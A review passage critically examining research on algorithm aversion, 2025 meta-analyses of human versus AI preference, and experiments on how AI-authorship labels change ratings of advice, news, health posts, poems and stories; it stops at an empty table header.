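In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023), participants from the United Kingdom played the manager of a flood protection organisation who had to predict a river's next high or low point and stack sandbags to match. In each of ten rounds, they made a forecast, saw advice labelled as coming from either an "algorithm" or an "expert", revised their forecast and then learned the true water level. The advice was identical under both labels. It was badly wrong in the first round, when following it cost 30% of a participant's starting money, and good in the other nine.

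Unlike the 2015 studies, this design measures the same person's reliance before and after an error. The researchers predicted that the weight of advice would fall more for the algorithm between the first and second rounds, but it did not. The estimated difference between the labels was 0.007, with a standard error of 0.137 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.26 to 0.28.

That interval is too wide to rule out an extra penalty for the algorithm, even one larger than the label effects of 0.10 to 0.16 that Logg and colleagues found. Only 87 people remained after exclusions, and Leffrang and colleagues say that a larger sample might have found a difference. Participants also saw the advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods next to each forecast, which may have persuaded them that the first error was an exception.

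Between the second and tenth rounds, the algorithm's advice gained more weight than the expert's. The difference was 0.275 in one analysis (p < 0.10) and 0.315 in another that also accounted for participants' initial expectations (p < 0.05). The paper presents this as growing appreciation over time. The evidence is weak because the comparison covers only two rounds and 76 people, and the difference is significant at the usual 5% level in only one of the two analyses.

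Another problem is that Leffrang and colleagues calculated the weight of advice from absolute distances, so moving away from the advice counts as following it. If someone first says 100 and then sees advice of 140, final answers of 90 and 110 both score 0.25. This matters most just after a bad forecast, when some people might deliberately move away from the advice.

*A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* (Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, 2022), a larger study than the flood experiment, found the penalty that the earlier experiment did not. For 18 days, 401 people made financial predictions in their everyday surroundings, with advice of varying accuracy from either a human or an algorithm. Throughout the 18 days, people used inaccurate advice less when it came from the algorithm. Chacon and colleagues conclude that an inaccurate algorithm is more likely to get a bad reputation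 than an equally inaccurate human.

The penalty followed a logarithmic curve, changing quickly at first and then flattening, so it changed as much between days 1 and 2 as between days 8 and 16. Chacon and colleagues describe the effect as fading and also say that advice taking stabilised over time. This seems more like people making up their minds early than regaining trust in the algorithm.

The two studies may be compatible. People may forgive an algorithm for one bad forecast among many good ones but give up on it more quickly than on a person when the bad forecasts continue. This explanation would also fit the results of Darrah and colleagues, whose algorithm was good overall, but the flood experiment is too small to test it.

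The 18-day study therefore only partly supports algorithm aversion in the strict sense. It shows that people penalise an algorithm more than a human for the same inaccuracy. But ignoring inaccurate advice is sensible, whereas the harmful behaviour in the 2015 paper was abandoning an algorithm that was better than the alternative.

### Direct and conceptual replications

A direct replication of the 2015 work has to repeat the paid choice between forecasters, both with and without first showing participants the model's errors. None of the experiments with numerical advice does this. Experiment 3 by Logg and colleagues uses the most similar materials, but it directly replicates only the control condition. Dietvorst and colleagues had found people in that condition roughly indifferent between the model and themselves, so Experiment 3, in which 66% chose the algorithm, found a somewhat stronger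 version of the same result.

The studies by Darrah and colleagues, the flood experiment, and the earlier experiment by Berger and colleagues are conceptual replications of the strict claim. The 18-day study is a conceptual replication of one part of the claim, that people react more strongly to an algorithm's errors. The third experiment by Bogert and colleagues tests that part more loosely, because its participants received bad advice but no feedback.

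The strict claim has one successful direct replication, Jung and Seiter's repeat of Study 3b. *Replication report resources* describes it as the only published replication of the 2015 paper, but the course may not cover the most recent work, since the companion chapter *Selecting a study for replication* gives a citation count from February 2023. Even so, there seems to be no large replication of the choice experiments by several independent laboratories, and no published direct replication of the studies that used the MBA admissions task.

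That is a small base for a paper with 1,359 citations at the time of the count. Cost does not prevent further attempts. *Replication report resources* plans a new version of Study 3b with 250 people in each of the four conditions. If the true effect is a drop of 14 percentage points, as in the original, the study would have a 99% chance of detecting it.

### Could the change of task explain the conflict?

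In a choice task, someone who thinks a model is slightly better than they are will choose it, and a slight loss of confidence in the model is enough to reverse that choice. In a judge-advisor system, the same loss of confidence might lower the weight they give the advice from 0.45 to 0.40. A modest change in trust could therefore look like a large effect in the 2015 studies and be hard to detect in a small experiment with numerical advice.

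People also keep control in a judge-advisor system, because they see the advice, decide how far to move towards it and give the final answer themselves. In the 2018 follow-up to the original experiments, even limited control made people much more willing to use an imperfect model. Judge-advisor experiments give participants more freedom than that study did, so the task may weaken the aversion that researchers are trying to measure. In *Not So Averse After All*, Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz see a similar difficulty with the traditional measure, which asks people to abandon their own forecast in favour of the algorithm's. They replaced that measure with a new approach.

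These differences could shrink an effect, but they can't by themselves explain why people favoured the algorithm after seeing it err. The explanation also depends on which groups the researchers compared. Darrah and colleagues report how people who had received feedback treated advice under different labels, whereas the 2015 studies compared people who had seen the model's errors with people who had not.

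The two comparisons can give opposite impressions of the same behaviour. Suppose people start by giving an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.50 and a person's 0.35, as in Experiment 2 by Logg and colleagues, and that watching both make the same errors lowers these weights to 0.42 and 0.33. The algorithm's advice has lost four times as much weight as the person's, but people still give it more. Comparing the labels after feedback would show appreciation, while comparing reliance on the algorithm before and after feedback would show aversion. The weights after feedback are invented, but in the third experiment by Bogert and colleagues, people likewise penalised the algorithm more for bad advice and still gave its advice more weight overall.

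Darrah and colleagues' results suggest that people don't switch to the human's numerical advice after learning that an algorithm is imperfect, since participants still favored the algorithm's advice. We can't tell from the abstract whether the algorithm's errors reduced trust more than the same errors by a human would have, because it does not report a comparison group without feedback.

The change of task also does not fully explain the results, because the 18-day study used a judge-advisor system and still found that people penalised an inaccurate algorithm more than an inaccurate human. How bad the advice was and how long it stayed bad may matter at least as much as whether people choose a forecaster or revise an estimate. No experiment described here varied both the task and the algorithm's quality, so their separate effects are unknown.

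## What the meta-analyses find across hundreds of comparisons

Experiments on how people respond to algorithms cover medical diagnoses, job interviews, news stories and restaurant service as well as numerical advice. A meta-analysis puts the results of such experiments on a common scale, usually Cohen's d, and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In 2025, three teams published large meta-analyses of experiments that compare responses to AI with responses to people. In all three, a negative d means that people favoured the human.

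*Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found an average d of −0.21. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 effect sizes from about 119,000 people and found an average of −0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to −0.08). *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) used 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Its main result is that d averages 0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) where people see AI as more capable than humans and the task as not needing personalisation, and −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37) everywhere else.

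An average effect of −0.21 is small. If scores followed a bell curve, a random person responding to the AI would still respond more favourably about 44% of the time than a random person responding to a human.

One experiment can also produce several effect sizes. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from the business school where Valenzuela works, describes the data as 440 experiments, but *Descriptive Statistics*, the team's published analysis output, counts 172 studies, one of which supplied 24 effect sizes.

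These averages mostly concern algorithm aversion in the broad sense. Zehnle and colleagues could classify the AI's performance relative to the human's in only 165 of the 440 comparisons, and being told how well an algorithm performs is still different from watching it make mistakes.

### Why an average is not a replication

A meta-analysis reuses existing results, often including the original one, whereas a replication collects new data that could contradict the original. The article list in Qin and colleagues' supplement includes both Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) and Logg and colleagues (2019). A negative average doesn't confirm the first or refute the second, since each paper's finding may hold for its own procedure.

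If half of all experiments had a true effect of 0.30 and the other half had one of −0.72, the average would be −0.21, but no experiment would have an effect near that. Adding more experiments of both kinds would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't describe any of them better. Averaging also can't remove a flaw that many of the experiments share, such as labels that mention the human's expertise but not the algorithm's.

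Nor do the three meta-analyses amount to three independent confirmations. They draw on largely the same literature, so they probably share many studies.

### How far a new result could fall from the average

The confidence interval around an average shows how precisely researchers have estimated the average. It doesn't show how much the effects differ. For that, meta-analysts estimate tau (τ), the standard deviation of the true effects. It measures how much results would still vary if every study had an unlimited number of participants. Tau and the standard error of the average (SE) together give a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study should fall 95% of the time:

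prediction interval ≈ average ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²)

*Descriptive Statistics* reports an average of −0.2107, with a standard error of 0.0382 and a τ² of 0.2493 (τ is about 0.50). The 95% prediction interval is −0.2107 ± 1.96 × √(0.0382² + 0.2493), or about −1.19 to 0.77. The published interval is −1.20 to 0.78 because the software uses a multiplier slightly above 1.96. The 95% confidence interval is only −0.29 to −0.14.

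There is strong evidence that the average effect is negative, but a new experiment could plausibly find anything from severe aversion to strong appreciation. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third are positive, about half show aversion of at least 0.2, and about a fifth show appreciation of at least 0.2.

Some research teams find aversion and others find appreciation, but more than half of the variance (0.1396 of the 0.2493) lies between effect sizes from the same article. Results therefore also vary a great deal when one team changes the task, the outcome or the description of the AI.

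Li and colleagues found similar variation. The middle half of their effect sizes ran from −0.43 to 0.26, and they estimated that 93% of the observed variation (I²) reflects real differences instead of sampling error.

### Capability and personalisation

To explain the variation, Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't call for attention to individual circumstances. Under this account, people prefer the human if either condition fails. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives predicting a product's sales as a task that meets both conditions. Diagnosing skin cancer fails the second, because patients want a doctor to consider their particular case even if the AI is at least as accurate.

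The supplement divides the effect sizes into four groups. These are the results after the researchers removed eight outliers:

| Context | Effect sizes | Average d | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personalisation unnecessary | 106 | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, personalisation necessary | 27 | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI not more capable, personalisation necessary | 181 | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
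| AI not more capable, personalisation unnecessary | 92 | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The averages fit the account well. The claim that capability is not enough depends on the second row, which has only 27 effect sizes from 14 samples, but its average stayed between −0.36 and −0.43 when the researchers moved the cut-offs or dropped studies with lower quality scores.

The account is less useful for predicting a single experiment. Even in the first row, the standard deviation of the true effects is 0.31, which implies that about one in five such experiments has a true effect in favour of the human.

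A bigger problem is that the ratings of the two beliefs came from coders, not the participants. The coders rated AI's capability and the need for personalisation after the experiments were over. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) counts 93 decision contexts, such as cancer diagnosis, but people in the same context can disagree. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who may regard screening CVs as impersonal while the applicants regard it as very personal, and a single rating can't be right for both.

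The coders may also share the attitudes that the experiments measured. A coder who prefers human doctors may therefore rate AI as less capable at medicine. The ratings would then predict the results partly because both reflect the same preference.

The contexts also differ in ways other than capability and personalisation, because researchers did not randomly assign experimental designs to them. In a medical scenario, the natural comparison is between AI and a doctor, whereas Logg and colleagues, who asked people to guess a man's weight, compared an algorithm with other participants. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average effect was −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 when the human was not (p = 0.012 for the difference). If experts usually perform the tasks that seem personal, an effect attributed to personalisation could instead come from the choice of human.

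Capability has better support than personalisation. When Qin and colleagues replaced personalisation with a rating of how emotional each context was, average results still differed by capability. Contexts with capable AI averaged 0.07 if unemotional and 0.18 if emotional, while the others averaged −0.53 and −0.50 respectively. The other two teams coded capability separately and found a difference in the same direction. In *Descriptive Statistics*, d was −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when they were equal and −0.11 when the AI was better. Li and colleagues estimate that acceptance is 0.48 higher where people perceive the AI as more capable, though only 21 of their 287 effect sizes fall in that category.

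For personalisation, the closest comparison by Zehnle and colleagues is between AI that shows it can recognise what is unique about a person, which averaged −0.13, and AI that doesn't, which averaged −0.24. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Valenzuela told Esade that any AI signalling this ability will get more positive responses, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

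### Subjective tasks

In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) offer an older explanation for the mixed results. They argue that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, because they believe algorithms lack the abilities such tasks require. Boston University's 2020 summary of the same title defines objective tasks as those involving measurable facts, and subjective tasks as more open to interpretation and based on opinion or intuition. The evidence comes from four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000.

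One field study ran four Facebook advertisements, each offering either dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. According to the researchers' summary, *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), 2.1% clicked on the human's advertisement for dating advice and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, which did not differ significantly. Dating and finance differ in many ways besides subjectivity, so subjectivity may not explain the different results. Facebook also helps decide who sees each advertisement, so the four audiences may not have been alike.

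A laboratory experiment avoids the first problem by keeping the task the same. Participants predicted a stock index with an algorithm's help, after reading either that numerical indicators drive stock prices or that feelings and intuition do. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the objective description and 0.22 with the subjective one. Among participants who also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions, reliance was 0.40 and 0.36, so most of the gap disappeared. This is good evidence that perceived subjectivity can reduce reliance on an algorithm, at least for a forecast.

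The other field study is harder to interpret. An advertisement for algorithmic dating advice got more clicks when it added that studies show objective, quantifiable data are the best way to choose whom to date. The study had no advertisement for a human adviser with a similar promise, so it isn't clear whether people clicked because the added sentence made dating sound more objective or because it was a good sales pitch.

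The meta-analyses give little support to the idea that task subjectivity explains the results across the literature as a whole. In the data of Zehnle and colleagues, the average effect was −0.26 for subjective tasks and −0.19 for objective ones. The difference of 0.07 has a standard error of 0.08, so subjective tasks could produce anywhere from about 0.23 more aversion to 0.09 less. Only 69 of the effect sizes came from subjective tasks.

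In the supplement to Qin and colleagues, contexts that involved emotion but little logical reasoning averaged 0.03, while those that involved a lot of both averaged −0.40. This is the opposite of what we would expect if aversion were strongest where intuition matters most. However, the first figure comes from only 13 samples.

These results don't contradict the stock-index experiment, which changed how participants saw one task. Coders classified tasks by their own judgment, and may have called a task objective when participants saw it as a matter of intuition.

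### Design features and conflicting moderators

The teams also compared experiments by how researchers had run them. A characteristic that goes along with larger or smaller effects is called a moderator. On several moderators the three analyses disagree:

| | Zehnle and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within- or between-participant design | More aversion within (−0.38 against −0.19) | More appreciation between | No difference |
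| Behaviour or attitudes | No significant difference (−0.14 for behaviour, −0.23 otherwise) | More appreciation in attitudes | Lower acceptance in behaviour, by 0.27 |
| Robots and human-like AI | Most aversion to robots (−0.83) | More appreciation of robots than of algorithms | Lower acceptance of human-like AI, by 0.38 |

The two analyses disagree most about robots, but the −0.83 is based on only 13 effect sizes. Qin and colleagues' result is also about the strength of appreciation in contexts where it occurs, so the two analyses may cover different robots doing different jobs.

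The meta-analyses define behaviour differently. Li and colleagues count an intention to use AI as behavioural, which puts 160 of their 287 effect sizes in that category. In the comparison by Zehnle and colleagues in the table, only 67 of 440 are classed as behavioural. A later section looks at why attitudes and behaviour might differ.

The result also depends on which other variables are in the model. Without adjustment, Li and colleagues found averages of −0.17 for behaviour and −0.12 for attitudes, which did not differ significantly (p = 0.74). The gap of 0.27 appeared in a model with 22 explanatory variables. Adjustment can reveal a difference that other variables mask, but 61 articles are few for separating the effects of 22 variables that often occur together.

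Zehnle and colleagues also claim that effects shrink as experiments become more like real life, and that aversion is therefore often an artefact of how researchers study it. Their separate comparisons support this only weakly. Aversion was slightly smaller when participants' payment depended on their answers (−0.16 against −0.22), but slightly larger in field studies (−0.25 against −0.21) and with richer material than plain text (−0.26 against −0.20). None of these differences is significant, and only 21 effect sizes came from the field. Li and colleagues did find acceptance 0.36 higher with incentives, again in the model with 22 variables.

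### Has aversion declined?

Zehnle and colleagues and Li and colleagues both find less aversion in newer publications. These are the averages from *Descriptive Statistics*:

| Published | Effect sizes | All responses | Judgements, such as of competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | 29 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | – |
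| 2015–2019 | 97 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | 300 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

Judgements of AI improved steadily, and in the newest studies people rated it about as competent as humans on average. They still felt slightly less positive about it and were slightly less inclined to use it. Across all responses combined, aversion to AI dropped after 2019 but did not decline steadily.

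Li and colleagues estimate that acceptance rises by 0.02 a year after adjusting for the other features they coded. That is 0.2 over a decade, which is larger than the average aversion they found.

Neither trend shows that attitudes changed among the same people, or even among similar people. Later researchers studied different systems and tasks, and after the 2019 paper on algorithm appreciation they may have been more likely to look for situations in which people favour the algorithm. Adjusting for coded study features removes only some of these differences. Separating a change in attitudes from a change in what researchers choose to study would require repeating the same experiment every few years.

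The trend is also weak evidence about chatbots. Esade reports that resistance has declined especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, but the newest publications in the data date from 2023, and researchers must have run many of those experiments before ChatGPT's release.

### Publication bias

If journals prefer significant results, a meta-analysis of published work will exaggerate the effect. The usual sign is that small studies show larger effects than big ones, because a small study needs a large effect to reach significance. Egger's test checks for this relationship between effect size and precision.

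Li and colleagues used this test and several others, and concluded that publication bias was minimal. However, they included only peer-reviewed work from outlets in the top half of their field by impact factor, so they had no unpublished results to compare with the published ones. This rule might also favour striking findings.

Qin and colleagues did include unpublished work, and their results are less reassuring. They tested for publication bias separately in each of the three groups of contexts where people favour humans. Where AI is not more capable and personalisation is necessary, Egger's test was significant (p = 0.002), and published studies showed 0.83 more aversion than unpublished ones. But small studies in this group tended to show less aversion than large ones, and withholding small studies that found nothing would produce the opposite pattern. Where AI is more capable but personalisation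 is necessary, Egger's test was not significant (p = 0.10), and published studies showed 0.82 less aversion than unpublished ones. In the remaining group, neither Egger's test nor the difference between published and unpublished studies was significant. The gaps of about 0.8 are larger than any of the group averages, but they must be based on very few unpublished studies, since only two of the articles listed as included are from preprint servers.

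Zehnle and colleagues also ran publication-bias tests, but *Descriptive Statistics* leaves out the results and refers readers to the code.

The standard tests for publication bias check for results missing on one side, which may be the wrong pattern to check for here. Since 2019, a significant preference for algorithms has been as publishable as a significant preference for humans, so the studies most likely to go unpublished are those that found no difference. Their absence would barely change the average, but it would inflate tau and make the field look more divided than it is.

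## How a label changes ratings of the same content

Rating tasks can show how a label affects ratings of a particular text, because people score the same words under different labels. The meta-analyses can't show this because they average over many kinds of task. Rating tasks test algorithm aversion only in the broad sense. Their results also matter for policy, because China and the European Union have adopted rules that require labels on some AI-generated content.

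### Crossing the actual source with the label

Suppose a researcher collects advice written by people and by a language model, labels every text truthfully, and finds that readers rate the two kinds equally. Perhaps neither the text nor the label affects the ratings, or perhaps the model writes better advice but the AI label lowers its ratings enough to cancel the advantage. With only truthful labels, the researcher can't tell which explanation is right, because the text and the label always change together.

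The solution is to show each kind of text under each label. This crossed design has four cells: human text labelled human, human text labelled AI, AI text labelled human, and AI text labelled AI. The label is false in two of the cells, so researchers have to tell participants the truth afterwards.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used this design to study advice for a friend facing a breakup. These are the average quality ratings from their second experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5:

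| | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written advice | 3.67 | 3.28 | −0.39 |
| AI-written advice | 4.13 | 3.95 | −0.18 |
| Advantage of the AI text | 0.46 | 0.67 | |

The AI-written advice scored higher under both labels, with an average difference of 0.57 points between the rows. The AI label lowered ratings of both kinds of advice, by 0.29 points on average. This difference between the columns is the effect of the label, since both columns contain the same texts.

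If the researchers had used only truthful labels, they would have had just two of these numbers, 3.95 for the AI advice and 3.67 for the human advice. The difference of 0.28 is the AI text's advantage minus the label's penalty (0.57 − 0.29). From that difference alone, the text's advantage would have looked about half as large as it was, and the researchers could not have detected the penalty.

The design can also show whether the label lowers ratings more for one kind of text than another. Here the penalty was 0.21 points larger for human-written advice, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096).

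Many experiments use text from only one source and change only the label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that this design can estimate the effect of the label but not of the actual source. That is enough if the label is the only question, although the result may not carry over to text from the other source.

*Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression* (2021) used jokes to test three of the four combinations of author and label. Half of the ratings of each human-written joke came from people who believed that an AI had written it. The AI-written jokes were always labelled truthfully, to make it more believable that an AI could have written the others. The human-written jokes scored 2.83 under the human label and 2.77 under the AI label, a standardised difference of only 0.05 (p = 0.083). No AI-written jokes were labelled as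 human, so we can't tell whether that label would have made them seem funnier.

### Advice that readers liked more and marked down

In the breakup experiment, each of the 500 participants read five texts drawn at random from a pool of 100, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Each participant saw the same label on all five texts, and rated quality by how strongly they agreed that they would be satisfied with the advice.

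The published average ratings are 4.05 for AI-written advice against 3.46 for human-written advice (d = 0.53), and 3.60 under the AI label against 3.91 under the human label (d = 0.26). These differ slightly from the averages of the four cells, probably because the cells contain unequal numbers of ratings. The same people can prefer AI-written text and still rate text lower when it is labeled as AI-written, because the preference is a response to the words and the penalty to what they believe about the author.

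The label effect is the more secure of the two results, because the same texts appeared under both labels, so the way they were selected matters less. Festor and colleagues took the texts from an earlier project that had asked both people and GPT-4 to sound human, and kept the 50 from each source that readers had judged most human. This made the false labels easier to believe, but it also limits the comparison between human and AI advice to an unusual set of texts. The texts that sound most human may not be the best advice people can write.

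Participants also rated three kinds of empathy. The AI advice scored higher than the human advice for recognising the friend's feelings (4.17 against 3.50) and for wanting to help (4.28 against 3.93), but no higher for seeming to share those feelings. The label had a clear effect only on this last rating, which was 3.08 under the AI label and 3.41 under the human one. Readers may doubt that a machine can feel anything, which would explain the difference.

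The paper describes its evidence for a label penalty as limited. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect on any of the four ratings, and in the second it had a significant effect on only two. But the researchers required p < 0.01 for significance, and several results came close, including quality in the first experiment (p = 0.038) and wanting to help in the second (p = 0.012). In both experiments, the average was lower under the AI label than under the human label for all four ratings and both kinds of text, or 16 comparisons out of 16. These comparisons aren't independent, since the same people gave all four ratings, but the pattern looks more like a small penalty on every rating than no penalty.

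The first experiment also used a less noticeable label. Its instructions mentioned the author three times, and 288 of the 931 participants (31%) couldn't correctly recall what they had been told. In the second experiment, every page repeated the label beside an icon of a person or a robot, and the share who got this wrong fell to 17%. The average penalty in quality ratings rose from 0.17 to 0.29 points. A more noticeable label may well have a larger effect, though two experiments are too few to be sure.

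Dropping people who forget the label can make the groups differ in other ways, because the forgetting happens after random assignment. The first experiment ended with 268 people under the AI label, 218 under the human label and only 155 with no label, so the groups lost people at very different rates. The second ended with groups of 255 and 245, which is more reassuring, but its result still describes only people who noticed the label and remembered it. Someone scrolling quickly through a website might respond less to the label.

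Festor and colleagues note that earlier experiments on empathy found clearer penalties. In two of these, participants described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply, whereas participants in the breakup study judged advice for somebody else. Learning that a machine wrote a reply may disappoint someone who wanted sympathy more than it disappoints a bystander.

### A labelled news article in a national sample

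The participants in the breakup study had signed up to a website for paid research. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a sample that better represents a whole country. Its 3,861 participants, who took part in mid-2024, came from a panel recruited from randomly selected British addresses.

All participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, the article ended with a round "AI" icon and the disclaimer "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The others saw no label. Everyone then answered four questions.

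| Outcome | Scale | Effect of the label | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the article's accuracy | 1–5 | −0.163 | −0.23 to −0.09 |
| Interest in learning more about basic income | 1–4 | −0.096 | −0.16 to −0.03 |
| Likelihood of supporting basic income | 1–5 | −0.022 | −0.11 to 0.07 |
| Concern about online misinformation | 1–5 | −0.014 | −0.10 to 0.07 |

The label made people slightly less confident in the article and slightly less interested in the subject. The last two results are more informative than most findings of "no significant difference" because their intervals are narrow enough to rule out a drop in support of more than about a tenth of a point. Opinions on basic income probably rest on political views that one article can't change much, whoever wrote it.

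In the same experiment, half of the participants read an article that gave only the arguments in favour of basic income, and half read a balanced one. The one-sided article lowered confidence in accuracy by 0.101 points. Saying that ChatGPT wrote the article lowered it by 0.163 points, so the label reduced confidence at least as much as leaving out the opposing arguments did.

Before the article, Wang and colleagues also gave half of the participants a short introduction explaining that generative AI can produce human-like writing and that news organisations had begun to use it. The label's penalty was 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the introduction and 0.08 among those who had. The researchers had expected the introduction to increase the penalty. They suggest that it made AI writing seem more normal. Just over half of the people asked said they had heard little or nothing about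 generative AI, so some of them may have first learned from the label that a chatbot could write news.

The label's wording and the page's layout limit what this result can show about AI labels in general. People associate the word "disclaimer" with warnings, and ratings under a label that names ChatGPT also reflect readers' opinions of that product. The unlabelled page looked like the BBC's work, so the label may have removed the BBC's credibility as well as adding doubts about AI.

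Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier results conflict partly because they came from volunteers rather than representative samples. Their experiment doesn't test this, since it had no volunteer group. It also covered only one topic, and a representative sample of people doesn't show whether the result holds for other topics. The label might matter more for a report on a medical trial, or less for a football result.

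### True and false health posts

The British experiment used an article on one subject and didn't vary whether its claims were true, so it can't show whether a label helps people tell good information from bad. To test this in China in spring 2024, researchers used GPT-4 to write eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Each of the 433 participants rated the credibility of all eight, from 1 to 5. The researchers randomly showed each post either without a label or under a red line that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI."

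The label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by 0.71, both the opposite of what the researchers predicted. People rated true posts about 0.84 points above false ones without the label, but with it they rated false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The label seems to have removed people's ability to tell true posts from false ones.

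The researchers explain this with two stereotypes. People may see machines as objective, which would raise ratings of a false claim that sounds factual, and as lacking human expertise, which would lower ratings of a careful explanation. This is possible, but the first stereotype would have to dominate for false posts and the second for true posts, even though readers didn't know which posts were true.

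A simpler explanation is that people who saw the label may have paid less attention to the text, or felt unsure and chose an answer nearer the middle of the scale. Either would explain why the label moved both kinds of post towards about the same score. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't measure how carefully people read or how confident they were.

Another possible cause is that participants saw labelled and unlabelled posts side by side. When only some items carry a warning, readers tend to find the others more credible, according to research cited in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. This could account for part of the gap between labelled and unlabelled true posts. It can't explain the result for false posts, because it should have made the unlabelled ones more credible too, yet they scored much lower than the labelled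 ones.

The size of the effect also depended on the topic. For people with average attitudes to AI, the label raised the credibility of false posts about food by 1.05 points. Given the overall average of 0.71, the rise for false posts about disease must have been only about 0.4. Each topic had just two false posts, so one unusual post could account for much of the difference. The drop for true posts was larger among people with more negative attitudes to AI, as one would expect if the label brings those attitudes to mind. The rise for false posts is surprising enough that it needs replicating with many more posts before anyone bases a labelling policy on it.

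### When a label says more than "human" or "AI"

Among these experiments, the AI label lowered ratings most for poetry, possibly in part because of how the label was worded. Porter and Machery had people rate ten poems. Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky had written one each, and ChatGPT 3.5 had written the other five in the styles of five other poets. One group read that a named poet had written each poem, another read that "an AI program" had written it, and a third read nothing about the author.

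Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the data from the 696 participants. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who saw a poet's name rated the poems 0.81 points higher than people who saw the AI label (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.99). In the group without labels, the AI poems scored 5.30 and the human poems 4.18. As with the breakup advice, readers preferred the AI's writing but rated poems lower when they carried the AI label. If the two effects add up, then with truthful labels the AI poems would have scored about 0.3 points higher than the human poems, instead of 1.1.

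But the label effect of 0.81 isn't a pure comparison of "human" with "AI". As Chen and colleagues point out, readers who saw the human label learned both that a person wrote the poem and that the person was a known poet. Readers would probably rate a poem higher under Shakespeare's name than under an unknown person's, even if nobody mentioned AI. To separate the effects of human authorship and fame, the experiment would have needed a group who read that an unknown person had written the poems.

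The AI label can also be the more detailed one. In the German experiment reported in *The impact of text topic and assumed human vs. AI authorship*, the human label described the writer only as "a human author". The ChatGPT label gave the full form of the name, described the system as a chatbot based on machine learning, and named the company that developed it. Any difference in ratings could come from the extra description or from the attention it drew to the label.

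Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, used more closely matched labels, both of which named an author and suggested some skill. They attributed two stories of about 200 words, both written by Anthropic's model Claude, to either "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing". The average of four ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.72 under the human label and 4.52 under the AI label, a difference that was not significant.

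Even with these labels, readers thought J. Taylor had spent about 148 minutes on the story and Claude about 6. Most people assume that an AI writes quickly, so any AI label in real life would lead to this belief, and it is reasonable to count its consequences as part of the label effect. With the poems, however, the researchers told readers that the author was Shakespeare, which nobody would infer from the word "human".

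It's less clear that beliefs about effort affect how much people like a story. Among readers who saw the AI label, those who thought the story had taken longer to write also enjoyed it more (r = 0.37). Todasco and Cesare take this as support for the idea that people judge quality by effort, but people who enjoy a story may also assume that it took longer to write. The label cut the estimated writing time by a factor of 23 but lowered ratings by only 0.2 points, so if beliefs about effort matter, either their effect is weak or something else about the label offset it.

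The story experiment also had too few people to settle whether a penalty exists. It had 254 participants across three conditions after 46 were excluded, mostly for not remembering the author. The 95% confidence interval for the label effect runs from a penalty of about 0.64 points to a benefit of about 0.24. The average may also hide an effect that depends on people's attitudes toward AI. People with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story under the AI label than under the human one, while people with a high opinion showed no such difference.

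A much larger project on creative writing did find a penalty. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people. Disclosing that AI was involved lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to a summary by Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. The drop for Todasco and Cesare's stories was 4.2%, which is about as consistent with a penalty of the usual size as with no penalty, so their result should not be counted as a failure to replicate.

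The human label also varied within that project. The first experiment compared ChatGPT with "a poet", and several later ones compared it with "a participant in a prior study", who presumably seemed less skilled. The penalty also appeared in experiments with the plainer label, so it did not depend on presenting the human as a professional.

### Comparing the sizes

The information needed to calculate Cohen's d is missing for the poems and the health posts, so the table also gives each effect as a share of the rating scale's range, which is 4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Unlike d, this share doesn't account for how much ratings vary. For the news article, the standard errors imply that ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9.

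| Content and rating | AI label compared with | Effect in points | Share of the scale | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
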